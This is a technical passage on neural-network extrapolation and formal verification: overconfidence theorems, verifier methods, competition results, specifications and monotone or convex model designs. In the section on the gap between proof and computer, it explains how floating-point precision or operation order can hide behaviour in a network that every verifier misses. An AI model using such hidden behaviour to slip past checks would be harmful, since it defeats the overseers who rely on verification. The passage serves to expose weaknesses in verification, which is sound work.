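P(A) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

P(A) depends only on the difference between the two scores. Far out along a ray, both scores change linearly with the distance t, so their difference has the form mt + c. Unless m is zero, P(A) tends to 1 or 0 as t grows, and the classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class.

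The previous section used the small network's output as this difference, for "yes" against "no". Inside the training range, the probability of "yes" was at most 73%. Far outside it, the classifier is almost certain of "yes" in both directions. At x = 10 the difference is 14.5, so the probability of "no" is about one in two million. At x = −10 the difference is 10, so the probability of "yes" is 99.995%.

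Hein and colleagues prove this for any number of classes. Along almost every ray, the probability of some class tends to 1 if no region has two classes with the same linear part. They consider such a region hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Dividing all scores by a constant, a common correction for overconfidence, makes the probability approach 1 more slowly but doesn't change the limit. With a divisor of 10, the probability of "yes" at x = 10 falls to 0.81, but by x = 100 it is again almost 1.

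They also trained networks on batches in which half the images were noise, with a penalty for confident predictions on the noise. This lowered confidence on noise and on images from unrelated tasks. But these are still ReLU networks, so the theorem applies far enough from the training data.

The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, such as unscaled laboratory values. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so a ray through the space of images soon reaches the limit of valid pixel values.

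Radial basis function networks behave in the opposite way. Each score is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps e^(−γr²), where r is the distance from the query to a training point. Far from all training points every bump is close to zero, so the scores are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues show that, with K classes, each probability is within ε of 1/K whenever the distance to the nearest training point satisfies

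r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(α / ln(1 + Kε)),

where α measures how much the weights differ between classes. With two classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is about 2.5. For every input further away than that, the probabilities lie between 49% and 51%. This is a certificate about f that covers almost the entire input space, and its proof needs only the weights and the positions of the training points.

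### Other model types on the same three points

All the models in the table exactly fit the three training points (0, 0), (0.5, 0.25) and (1, 1).

| Model | Far from the data | f(3) | f(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | Straight line | 4 | 14.5 |
| One sigmoid unit | Levels off | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Decision tree | Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian process | Returns to its prior mean | 0.0005 | 0 |
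| Quadratic polynomial | Parabola | 9 | 100 |
| True value, x² | | 9 | 100 |

The sigmoid model is f(x) = 4(16^x − 1)/(16^x + 44), a rescaled S-shaped curve. It approaches 4 as x increases and −0.09 as x decreases. Networks of tanh units behave similarly, because tanh is itself a rescaled sigmoid.

A decision tree compares a query's features with thresholds to place it in a group of training points, then returns the group's average output. The tree in the table has thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75, so it returns the output recorded at x = 1 for every query above 0.75.

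A Gaussian process with a stationary kernel predicts its prior mean plus a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, where similarity depends only on the separation between two inputs. With the usual bell-shaped kernel, the similarities approach zero far from the training points, so the prediction returns to the prior mean. The process in the table has a prior mean of 0, a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 0.5. At x = 3 it predicts roughly 0 ± 1, and the true value is nine standard deviations away. The wide interval correctly reflects that the data barely constrain the function at x = 3, but its width comes from the prior, which someone chose before seeing the data.

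The quadratic model is exactly right because the target is a quadratic. If the true function were the rival h from the first section, the model would be off by 5 at x = 3.

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input x converges exponentially to a constant on each side as x → ±∞. Their informal statement places this convergence at the border of the training domain, but the theorem does not say how soon the levelling begins. For example, the unit tanh(0.01x) is almost straight near zero, is still climbing through 0.46 at x = 50, and reaches 0.995 only at x = 300.

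They also combined sigmoid subnetworks of different depths, which cut the average squared error outside the range from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh curve. Combining subnetworks can improve predictions near the data, but far away their sum still levels off because each subnetwork does.

A sigmoid network can level off at values well outside the range of its training outputs. Rocha and colleagues fitted one to x² on [−3, 3], and it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest training output was 9.

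The same paper also reports results for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A single GELU unit is flat on one side and nearly straight on the other, but a network fitted to x² needs units that face both ways. Each group produces a line on its own side, so the network does not flatten on either. The trained network returned about 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the target is 40,000. Of 15 networks of different widths, 14 diverged on both sides.

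Networks that multiply features together extrapolate as polynomials. A survey, *Hadamard product in deep learning* (2025), states a theorem that, in an idealised regime, the output along a ray is a polynomial in the distance, of degree no higher than the network's own. Extrapolation is better when the network's degree matches the target function's. Xu and colleagues found that two-layer networks with squaring units extrapolated quadratics well, but four-layer ones, whose three successive squarings can produce terms up to the eighth power, did not.

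### A power law or an exponential

The features a developer supplies can determine the shape of the learned function outside the training range as much as the model does. In Experiment 1.2, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy data from [1, 2] and tested them on [2, 10]. The experiment compares x² with 4^(x−1), which are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and stay close in between. At x = 10, x² is 100 and 4^(x−1) is 262,144.

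A straight line fitted to log y against log x is a power law in the original units, and one fitted to log y against x is an exponential. The table gives relative errors, measured as in the sine experiment.

| Model | Data from | Error in range | Error beyond, if x² is true | Error beyond, if the exponential is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line, log x and log y | x² | 1.0% | 3.2% | 99.8% |
| Line, log x and log y | exponential | 3.1% | 5.6% | 99.8% |
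| Line, x and log y | x² | 3.2% | over 9,999% | 13.5% |
| Line, x and log y | exponential | 1.1% | over 9,999% | 12.8% |
| Neural network, raw x | x² | 1.2% | 85.1% | 100.0% |
| TabPFN, log x and log y | x² | 1.3% | 85.4% | 100.0% |

Outside the training range, the log-log line stayed close to x² and the other line stayed close to the exponential, whichever function the data came from. In-range errors were lower for the correct form each time, but only by about two percentage points.

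TabPFN is a pretrained model for tables that takes the training data as part of its input and makes predictions without updating its weights. The log-log features turn x² into a straight line, but TabPFN did not continue the line past the training range. Aguilar and colleagues explain that it clamps its predictions to the range of the training outputs. They report a similar error, 80.3%, on raw x.

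TabPFN clearly falls far short of the target, but its outputs may not be strictly clamped. If the test points are evenly spaced, a model that always output 4, the top of the noise-free training range, would have an error of about 90%. An error of 80.3% requires an average output of at least 8.

### Deep networks that drift to a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) observed that as inputs became less like the training data, the predictions of deep networks for images and text tended to move towards one constant, rather than growing without limit or becoming extremely confident. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimise the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For squared error, this is the average training output, about 0.42 for the three points above.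 For a standard classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

Kang and colleagues tested eight datasets, with shifts such as blur, sketches in place of photographs, and skin images from other countries. They measured each shift by training a simple classifier to tell the new inputs from the training inputs. The easier the two were to separate, the closer the average prediction was to the constant. In the networks that predicted both a value and its spread, the predicted spread grew with the shift, which counts against the simpler explanation that all outputs shrink.

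Kang and colleagues trace the drift to the network's internal layers. Training inputs produce activations that line up with the few directions that the next layer's weights amplify strongly. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the fixed bias terms dominate the output. When they set the activations at a late layer to zero, the remaining output was close to the optimal constant.

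The drift appears in averages over whole datasets and may not hold for a single query. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant. A network that estimates age from faces drifted towards the constant under blur but away from it under speckled noise, perhaps because the speckles resembled wrinkles. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only shifted examples that the model had misclassified. Models are often less confident on examples they misclassify, so that dataset is weaker evidence of the drift.

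A developer can use the drift by choosing what the network predicts. Suppose there are ten labels, and the reward is 1 for choosing the correct one, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards has an optimal constant of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 for each label and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains when its predictions drift close to that constant. In the experiments, such networks abstained more often as the shift grew. Standard classifiers almost never abstained, because their optimal constant includes no option to abstain.

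### How both findings can hold

Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two patterns by noting that softmax outputs cannot diverge, normalisation layers keep activations bounded, and inputs are high-dimensional. The first two factors do not explain the drift. Softmax probabilities are also bounded in Hein and colleagues' theorem, but they go to 1 instead of to the class shares. Kang and colleagues found similar internal trends with and without normalisation layers.

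The difference in the kind of shift is a better explanation. The theorems on ReLU networks keep the direction of the input fixed and increase its length without limit. Sketching or blurring a photograph changes the direction but keeps the length within the range possible for an image. Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of length at most 1.

One small network can show both effects. Suppose its input has two features, its training data lie near (1, 0), and its score for "yes" is 4·ReLU(x₁). At (1, 0) the score is 4 and the probability of "yes" is 98%. The input (0.05, 1) has almost the same length but points in an unfamiliar direction. Its score is only 0.2, and the probability falls to 55%. At (5, 100), a hundred times further along the same ray, the score is 20 and the probability is almost 1. The signal is weaker in the new direction, but it grows without limit as the input gets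 longer.

Layer normalisation can make a network's output level off for inputs of very large magnitude, even if all the later units are ReLUs. It shifts and rescales a layer's activations to have mean 0 and variance 1. If it follows the first set of weights W, with biases b, the activations for an input tv are tWv + b. As t grows, b becomes negligible and the rescaling cancels t, so the normalised activations, and therefore the output, approach values that depend only on the direction v, unless a skip connection bypasses the layer.

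*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) develops a theory of this effect for infinitely wide networks. It also notes that its condition for guaranteed instability is very unlikely to hold in very high dimensions, where most pairs of training inputs are nearly perpendicular. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that their networks were stable even without normalisation. But the level a normalised network approaches can differ between directions and need not be close to the average training output.

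## Proving bounds on a model's outputs over a chosen set of inputs

A model's type gives the general shape of its outputs far from the data, but an operator often needs a numerical bound. A hospital might ask whether its dosing network can ever recommend more than 50 milligrams for a patient under ten kilograms, even though the training data contain no such patient. Formal verification is an attempt to answer such questions by proving that f meets an output condition for every input in a chosen set X.

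A verifier is a program that looks for such a proof. It usually searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output breaks the condition, and returns "proved" if it can show that none exists (*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, 2026). It can also return "unknown" if it runs out of time or its method is too coarse. In standard terms, a verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, *No Soundness in the Real World*, 2025).

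The verifier uses the network's fixed weights, the input set and the output condition. It does not use the training data, so the input set can lie entirely outside the training range, and a proof there is as valid as one inside it.

### Interval propagation

The simplest method replaces each input and intermediate value in the network's calculation with a lower and an upper bound. For the small network f(x) = 1.5·ReLU(x) + ReLU(0.5 − x) − 0.5 and all x in [2, 3], the first unit's output lies in [2, 3]. The second unit receives 0.5 − x, which lies between −2.5 and −1.5, so its output is 0. The bounds on f are then 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 2.5 and 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 4, which match the exact range that the formula gave earlier.

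Inside the training range, the same method does worse. For x in [0, 1], the first unit lies in [0, 1] and the second in [0, 0.5], so the bounds on f are

0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.5.

The true range is [0, 1]. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 1.5 because it bounds each unit separately, without accounting for the fact that both receive the same x. It adds the largest output of the first unit, which occurs only at x = 1, to the largest output of the second, which occurs only at x = 0.

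Splitting the input set tightens the bounds. On [0, 0.5] the method gives [−0.5, 0.75], and on [0.5, 1] it gives [0.25, 1], which proves that f ≤ 1 on all of [0, 1]. No amount of splitting will prove that f ≥ 0, because the lower bound on the leftmost piece [0, b] is always −b. Pieces 0.01 wide are enough to prove that f ≥ −0.01.

The result on [2, 3] is exact because one unit stays on and the other stays off. Interval propagation can give loose bounds even when no unit changes state. On [0.1, 0.4], both units stay on and f equals 0.5x, so the true range is [0.05, 0.2], but interval propagation gives [−0.25, 0.5].

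### Linear bounds

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on the input. Suppose the input z to a ReLU unit lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. On that interval, the graph of ReLU lies below the straight line that joins its endpoints and above every line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

If z cannot change sign, the unit is already linear and needs no approximation.

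On [0, 1], the first unit of the small network simply equals x. The second has z = 0.5 − x, l = −0.5 and u = 0.5, so its upper line is 0.5 − 0.5x. Substituting this line gives

f(x) ≤ 1.5x + (0.5 − 0.5x) − 0.5 = x,

which is at most 1. The lower line with α = 1 gives f(x) ≥ 0.5x, which is at least 0. Linear relaxation thus finds the exact range without any splitting. With α = 0 the lower bound would have been −0.5, so the choice of slope matters.

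CROWN is a family of verifiers that extends this idea to deep networks. It substitutes the lines layer by layer until both bounds on the output are linear functions of the original inputs, and the extremes of a linear function on a box are easy to compute. These verifiers also produce proven bounds for each neuron along the way (*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, 2026). α,β-CROWN, the most successful member of the family, improves the slopes by gradient ascent (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026). Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

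### Branch and bound

The small network is a favourable case, because both units have positive weights and f is therefore convex. Linear bounds are looser on a zigzag such as

s(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 2·ReLU(x − 2),

which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0 at x = 2 and rises to 1 again at x = 3. On [0, 3], the best slope for the second unit gives an upper bound of about 1.67. A verifier that has to prove s ≤ 1 would return "unknown" at this point, or report a suspected violation that turns out to be a false alarm when it runs the network on the suspect input.

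Branch and bound resolves such cases by splitting the problem on the state of one unit. If the second unit is off, x is at most 1 and s(x) = x, so s ≤ 1. If it is on, x is at least 1, and the linear bound becomes

s(x) ≤ x − 2(x − 1) + (x − 1) = 1.

Both halves meet the condition, so the proof is complete after one split. In general, the verifier bounds each subproblem, discards those it can prove, splits the rest and continues until nothing remains or it finds a real counterexample. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice of which unit to split largely determines the speed. Solving every candidate split to compare them would take too long, so verifiers use quantities they have already computed to estimate how much each unit loosens the bound.

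### Exact solvers and their cost

A developer can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, each undecided unit with input z and output y gets a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and the constraints

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

When a = 1, these constraints force y = z, and when a = 0, they force y = 0. The solver then looks for the largest or smallest possible output. If a could take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints would reduce to the same upper line as in linear relaxation, so the answer is exact only because a must be 0 or 1.

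Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat each unit as either on or off and use linear arithmetic to rule out combinations of these states. Some also record why a combination failed so they can skip others that would fail for the same reason.

All of these exact methods can take exponentially long. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. Exact verification is NP-complete (*E-Globe*, 2026), so no known algorithm is fast for every network. The methods are practical only because most units stay either on or off across a small input set. *E-Globe* saves time by bounding the worst case from both sides and stopping as soon as either bound is enough to decide whether the property holds. If researchers know the mechanism a network uses, a proof based on that mechanism may be shorter.

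Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 verification problems unsolved, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The problems involved six image classifiers trained specifically to be robust and easier to verify. For one of the wider networks, 14% of the problems remained unsolved.

### What current tools can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for verifiers, held since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Verifiers gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. The 2025 competition had 25 benchmarks, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

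The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A deliberately minimal tool, which searches for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%.

The 94% depends on which instances were chosen, so it is not the chance that a new problem will be solvable. Almost a third of the instances come from one sentence-classification benchmark, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of those. Without that benchmark, its share is 91%. The people who propose benchmarks also choose the instances, and some remove the ones that are too easy.

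The table shows how network size, number of inputs and breadth of the input set vary across some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input set | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to pixels of one photograph | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Slight changes to one photograph | 160 of 200 |
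| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Slight changes to one photograph | 123 of 200 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | Large regions of the input space | 186 of 186 |
| cersyve (controllers) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |

The largest network has 138 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,270 times as many, and some later models have around a trillion. Language models are also transformers, whose outputs are harder to bound. The transformers in the ViT benchmark have two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual layer normalisation with a simpler kind.

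For extrapolation, the breadth of the input set matters more than the parameter count. The proofs about the 138-million-parameter network cover altered versions of particular photographs, while the proofs that cover a whole state space are for networks with a few thousand parameters and at most six inputs. The competition results are therefore little evidence that verifiers could cover a broad region outside the training range for a large network with many inputs.

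### Whether "proved" is true

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance. They count an answer of "proved" as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed.

On the ViT benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. But ACT solved only 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 instances and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The ViT benchmark's proposers had removed most of the images for which an attack succeeds, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's perfect score could reflect either a real advance or a software fault, and the score alone doesn't show which.

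Two other benchmarks test soundness more directly. One turns logic puzzles with known answers into networks, and the other contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. On the second, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave eight.

Exact solvers can fail too. In *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) describe a case in which the commercial optimiser Gurobi could report that no counterexample existed on problems where the teams expected one. Ladner and colleagues suggest, as a long-term remedy, requiring tools to output their proofs so that others can check them.

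A counterexample is easier to check, since anyone can run the network on it. But the 2026 organisers found a problem with their earlier rule, which accepted a counterexample if it met the specification to within a small tolerance. Suppose the property is f(x) ≤ 1 for every x in [0, 1], which is true of the small network. With a tolerance of 0.001 on the input, x = 1.001 would count as a counterexample, because f(1.001) = 1.0015. One tool could prove the property while another reported a counterexample, and both would be scored as correct.

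Under the new rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated set, and the organisers compute the output using one fixed software program. If the output violates the property exactly as stated, the counterexample refutes any tool that claimed a proof. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the counterexample no longer counts against tools that disagree. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference output is itself rounded.

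### Properties that need no labels

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, which requires the network to give the same class to every slightly altered version of a labelled example. Such a property therefore depends on the example's label and covers only inputs close to the data. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from domain-specific properties, which depend on what the inputs and outputs mean.

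One example is ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 units in six layers, used to advise an aircraft on how to avoid a collision. The five inputs describe the distance, angles and speeds of the aircraft and an intruder. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

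Experts wrote ten properties for these networks. One states that if the intruder is close, directly ahead and approaching, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. People can see that this is right without a table of correct advisories. *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) calls such properties global because they constrain the sensor readings by their physical meaning instead of by closeness to a data point.

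Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which gives 186 instances. The first attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 with a time limit of 116 seconds. All three found that the property holds in 139 instances and fails in 47.

ACAS Xu is strong evidence that experts can state useful properties without labels and that verifiers can prove or disprove them, at least for small networks. It is weaker evidence about extrapolation because the regions these properties cover lie mostly within the training range. The developers trained the networks to reproduce a large table of scores that they had computed for a grid of possible encounters. The properties are also incomplete. For example, the one above rules out one advisory but does not determine which of the other four is right.

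### Properties of a whole domain

Fukuda and colleagues study global robustness over a box of inputs. For chosen numbers ε and δ, a network is globally robust if any two inputs in the box that differ by at most ε in each feature give outputs that differ by at most δ. Their example is adaptive cruise control, where similar traffic situations should never lead to drastically different commands.

Proving this requires reasoning about two runs of the network at once. For the small network with ε = 0.1, the two inputs differ by at most 0.1. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so each unit's outputs in the two runs also differ by at most 0.1. The outputs of f then differ by at most 1.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.25.

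This bound is too loose because it allows for both units changing f in the same direction. If the second input is larger, the first unit can only rise and the second can only fall, so the change in f lies between −0.1 and 0.15. The other case is symmetric, so the outputs never differ by more than 0.15.

SABRE, a verifier built by Fukuda and colleagues, splits the problem according to the sign of a difference between the two runs, whereas earlier tools split it according to whether a unit is on in one of them. They report that, on 817 problems including some from ACAS Xu, SABRE solved more instances than the alternatives and took less time. It is still incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some true properties.

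Global robustness guarantees that a function is stable, but a stable function can still be wrong. The small network's output can change by at most 1.5 between x = 2 and x = 3, while x² changes by 5. Any function with that guarantee must therefore differ from x² by at least 1.75 at one of the two points.

Monotonicity is another property of a whole domain. It means that increasing an input never decreases the output, or that it never increases the output. VNN-COMP 2026 included 50 monotonicity instances on ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. Ladner and colleagues do not yet describe the exact properties, so it is unclear how serious the violations are. The counterexamples do show that networks can lack a simple global property. A developer who needs monotonicity can instead build it into the model before training.

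The cersyve benchmark in the table concerns safety certificates, which are networks that mark some states of a controlled system as safe. It covers every state of the system within fixed limits. The verifier must prove that every marked state meets the safety constraint and that the system never moves from a marked state to an unmarked one. Three tools proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. Such a proof is useful to an operator because it covers states that no test run reached.

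The proof also depends on a model of how the system moves. In a related benchmark on the stability of a flying robot, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the robot's dynamics. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and refuted the rest. The proofs hold for the approximate robot, and they apply to the real one only as far as the learned dynamics are accurate in the states concerned. If some of those states lie outside the dynamics network's training data, that accuracy depends on how well the network extrapolates.

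### Input sets without limits

"The whole state space" in cersyve and the box in Fukuda and colleagues' definition both have fixed limits, which the methods rely on. The upper line for a ReLU unit joins the endpoints of an interval. If z can be any number, no straight line lies above ReLU everywhere, because it would need a slope of at least 1 on the right and at most 0 on the left. The integer constraints also use the finite bounds l and u.

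Some properties still hold for every input. None of the small network's three straight pieces goes below zero, so f ≥ 0 for every real number. The argument for global robustness did not depend on the size of x either. Most ReLU networks, however, grow without limit in some direction, so they have no finite upper bound over all inputs. Radial basis function networks do not grow this way, and their class probabilities approach equality far from the data.

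In practice, most quantities have physical limits, so a large finite box is enough. But widening the box allows more units to change state, which loosens the bounds obtained before any splitting.

### The gap between the proof and the computer

Nearly all verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers when they run a network. Szász and colleagues show that the difference between the exact and computed outputs can be arbitrarily large. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 0 because the format has no digit left for the 1, while in double precision it equals 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary from run to run on parallel hardware.

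An attacker can exploit this. Suppose someone adds the term

100 × (2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ − 1)

to the small network. In real arithmetic the term is zero, so every proof about f still goes through. Evaluated from left to right in single precision, the bracket equals −1, and the deployed network returns f(x) − 100 for every input. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this general kind, triggered by the precision or the order of operations, and misled every verifier they tested. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, because it still analyses a different function from the one in use.

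Without an attacker, the gap is usually much smaller. If a verifier proves f ≤ 0.9 and the requirement is f ≤ 1, ordinary rounding will rarely matter. It can matter more outside the training range, where numbers may be much larger. Near 100 million, neighbouring single-precision numbers are 8 apart, so the network cannot represent most of the inputs the proof covers. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as one way to get proofs that hold for the deployed network.

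### Who says what the right output is

The largest difficulty is knowing which bounds to verify, and faster tools and exact arithmetic would not remove it. Suppose one engineer believes that any output between 2 and 5 is acceptable from the small network f on [2, 3]. The verifier immediately proves that f stays within those limits, although the true function x² reaches 9 on this interval. A second engineer knows that the true function never falls below 4 there and asks the verifier to prove f(x) ≥ 4. It returns the counterexample x = 2, where f(2) = 2.5. This check exposes the error only because the second engineer knew something about the true function.

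Inside the training range, local robustness uses a data point's label as the right answer for nearby inputs. Outside the range there are no labels, so the nearest equivalent is to require that f stay close to its own output at the chosen point. The small network passes this test around x = 3, because f stays within 0.15 of f(3) = 4 on [2.9, 3.1], yet every output on that interval is too low by at least 4.5.

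The benchmarks obtain specifications in several other ways, some of which capture more about the world than others. In one benchmark from the power industry, a neural network proposes settings for an electricity grid, and the specification requires those settings to balance the power at each node and respect the limits on lines, generators and voltages. These rules come from physics and the equipment, so they apply even at demand levels absent from the training data. But the benchmark tests only small changes around demand levels known to have a workable solution.

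Another benchmark uses a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component. Some of the benchmark's properties require the prediction to fall within an expected range when the sensor readings fall within given ranges. These properties are useful only to the extent that the expected range is right, and engineers have to justify that range for conditions in which no component has yet failed.

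In one verification problem, a network generates pictures of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance in each picture. The property to prove is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Because the estimates also come from a learned function, a proof shows only that the two networks agree, and both could be wrong about a distance outside their training data.

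The input set is also part of the specification. A box over age, weight and blood pressure includes combinations that no patient has, and a counterexample may be one of them. The sentence benchmark has the same problem. It represents each sentence and its paraphrases as points in a 30-dimensional space and encloses them in a box. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but a point in such a box need not correspond to any sentence. Narrowing the set requires knowing which inputs are realistic, and outside the training range the data also can't show that.

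A weak specification, such as "the dose is never negative", is easy to justify but rules out few errors. A stronger one requires more knowledge of the true function, and a specification that fixed the right output to within a small tolerance everywhere would usually leave little reason to train a network. There is still reason to train one for the electricity grid, because checking a proposed solution takes much less work than finding one.

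## Building a guaranteed property into the model

A developer who can justify a simple property in advance can choose a formula that has it for every possible input, whatever weights training produces. The developer then doesn't have to look for a proof after training.

A bank may require that the credit score it gives an applicant never fall when the applicant's income rises and everything else stays the same. A model that meets this requirement by construction meets it even at an income of ten million, although nobody in the training data may have earned more than 100,000.

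The requirement does not determine how large the score is. Suppose incomes in the data run from 20 to 100, in thousands, and two models give the scores 500 + 2x and min(500 + 2x, 700). Neither score falls as income rises, and the two agree on every applicant in the data. At an income of 500, the first model gives 1,500 and the second gives 700. The small network is also monotone for x ≥ 0, where its slope is 0.5 and then 1.5, but f(3) = 4 is too low by 5.

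### Monotone networks and lattices

A neural network alternates weighted sums with a fixed unit function. If the unit function never decreases and no weight is negative, each step preserves order, and so does the whole network. With one hidden layer, the formula is

f(x) = c + Σₖ |wₖ| · σ(|vₖ|·x + bₖ),

where σ is the unit function and the constants bₖ and c can have either sign. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, mention squaring the weights as an alternative to absolute values. The bank needs the constraint only for income. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) describes a layer that takes absolute values only for chosen inputs. If the first layer has this form and all later weights are non-negative, the other features can still move the score either way.

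With a single input, a ReLU network with non-negative weights is always convex, meaning that its slope never decreases. It cannot represent a score that rises quickly at low incomes and levels off at high ones. If bounded units such as sigmoids replace the ReLU units, the network can approximate any monotone function within the training range, provided it has enough layers. But it levels off outside that range, so it cannot continue a rising trend, and it is harder to train.

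Sartor and colleagues get around the first limit while keeping ReLU by using non-positive weights. For example, the function min(x, 1), which rises and then levels off, equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The weights into and out of the ReLU unit are both −1, so their signs cancel and the function never decreases. They prove that ReLU networks with at least four layers and only non-positive weights can approximate any monotone function.

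Another design uses maxima and minima. Apart from one extra branch, the network in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has the form

f(x) = minⱼ Nⱼ(maxₖ (wⱼₖ·x + bⱼₖ)), with every wⱼₖ ≥ 0,

where each Nⱼ is a monotone function of one number. Taking a maximum or a minimum preserves order, so f is monotone. The capped credit score above is a simple case, the smaller of a rising line and a flat one.

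A lattice is a table of outputs at grid points, with interpolation between them. It is monotone in income if no entry is lower than its neighbour on the low-income side. A table with the values 0, 0.25 and 1 at x = 0, 0.5 and 1 reproduces the small network exactly on [0, 1]. Outside the table's range, a common rule is to use the output at the nearest edge point, which gives f(3) = 1, an error of 8. With 23 features, a single table needs more than eight million entries even with only two grid points per feature, so practical versions combine many small tables.

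On real credit data, requiring monotonicity often reduces accuracy only slightly. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, predicted defaults on five public datasets using boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, with and without monotonicity constraints. The constraints lowered the AUC, the probability of ranking a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter, by at most 2.9%. On the two largest datasets the loss was 0.2% or less. Four of the five test sets were random samples of the same data as the training sets, so these figures mostly measure the loss inside the training range.

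### Convex networks

Convexity can also be the property a developer wants. A one-layer formula for it is

f(x) = Σₖ wₖ · log(1 + e^(vₖ·x + bₖ)), with every wₖ ≥ 0.

Each term is a smoothed ReLU, and the inner weights vₖ can have either sign. Making them non-negative too gives a function that is both convex and monotone. Convex networks cannot represent a curve that rises and levels off, or one with two separate dips.

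A convex function of one variable never falls below the straight line through two of its points, except possibly between those points. Any convex model that fits the three training points therefore outputs at least 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 = 4 at x = 3. The small network is convex and outputs exactly this minimum, but another convex model that fits the same points could output 9 or 9,000.

*Concurrent enforcement of polyconvexity and true-stress-true-strain monotonicity in incompressible isotropic hyperelasticity* (Wollner, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks that compute the energy stored in stretched rubber. All four have a built-in form of convexity that keeps the modelled material stable. Three of them fitted a classic rubber dataset almost equally well. Wollner and colleagues report that even networks with similar errors inside the measured range differed markedly outside it.

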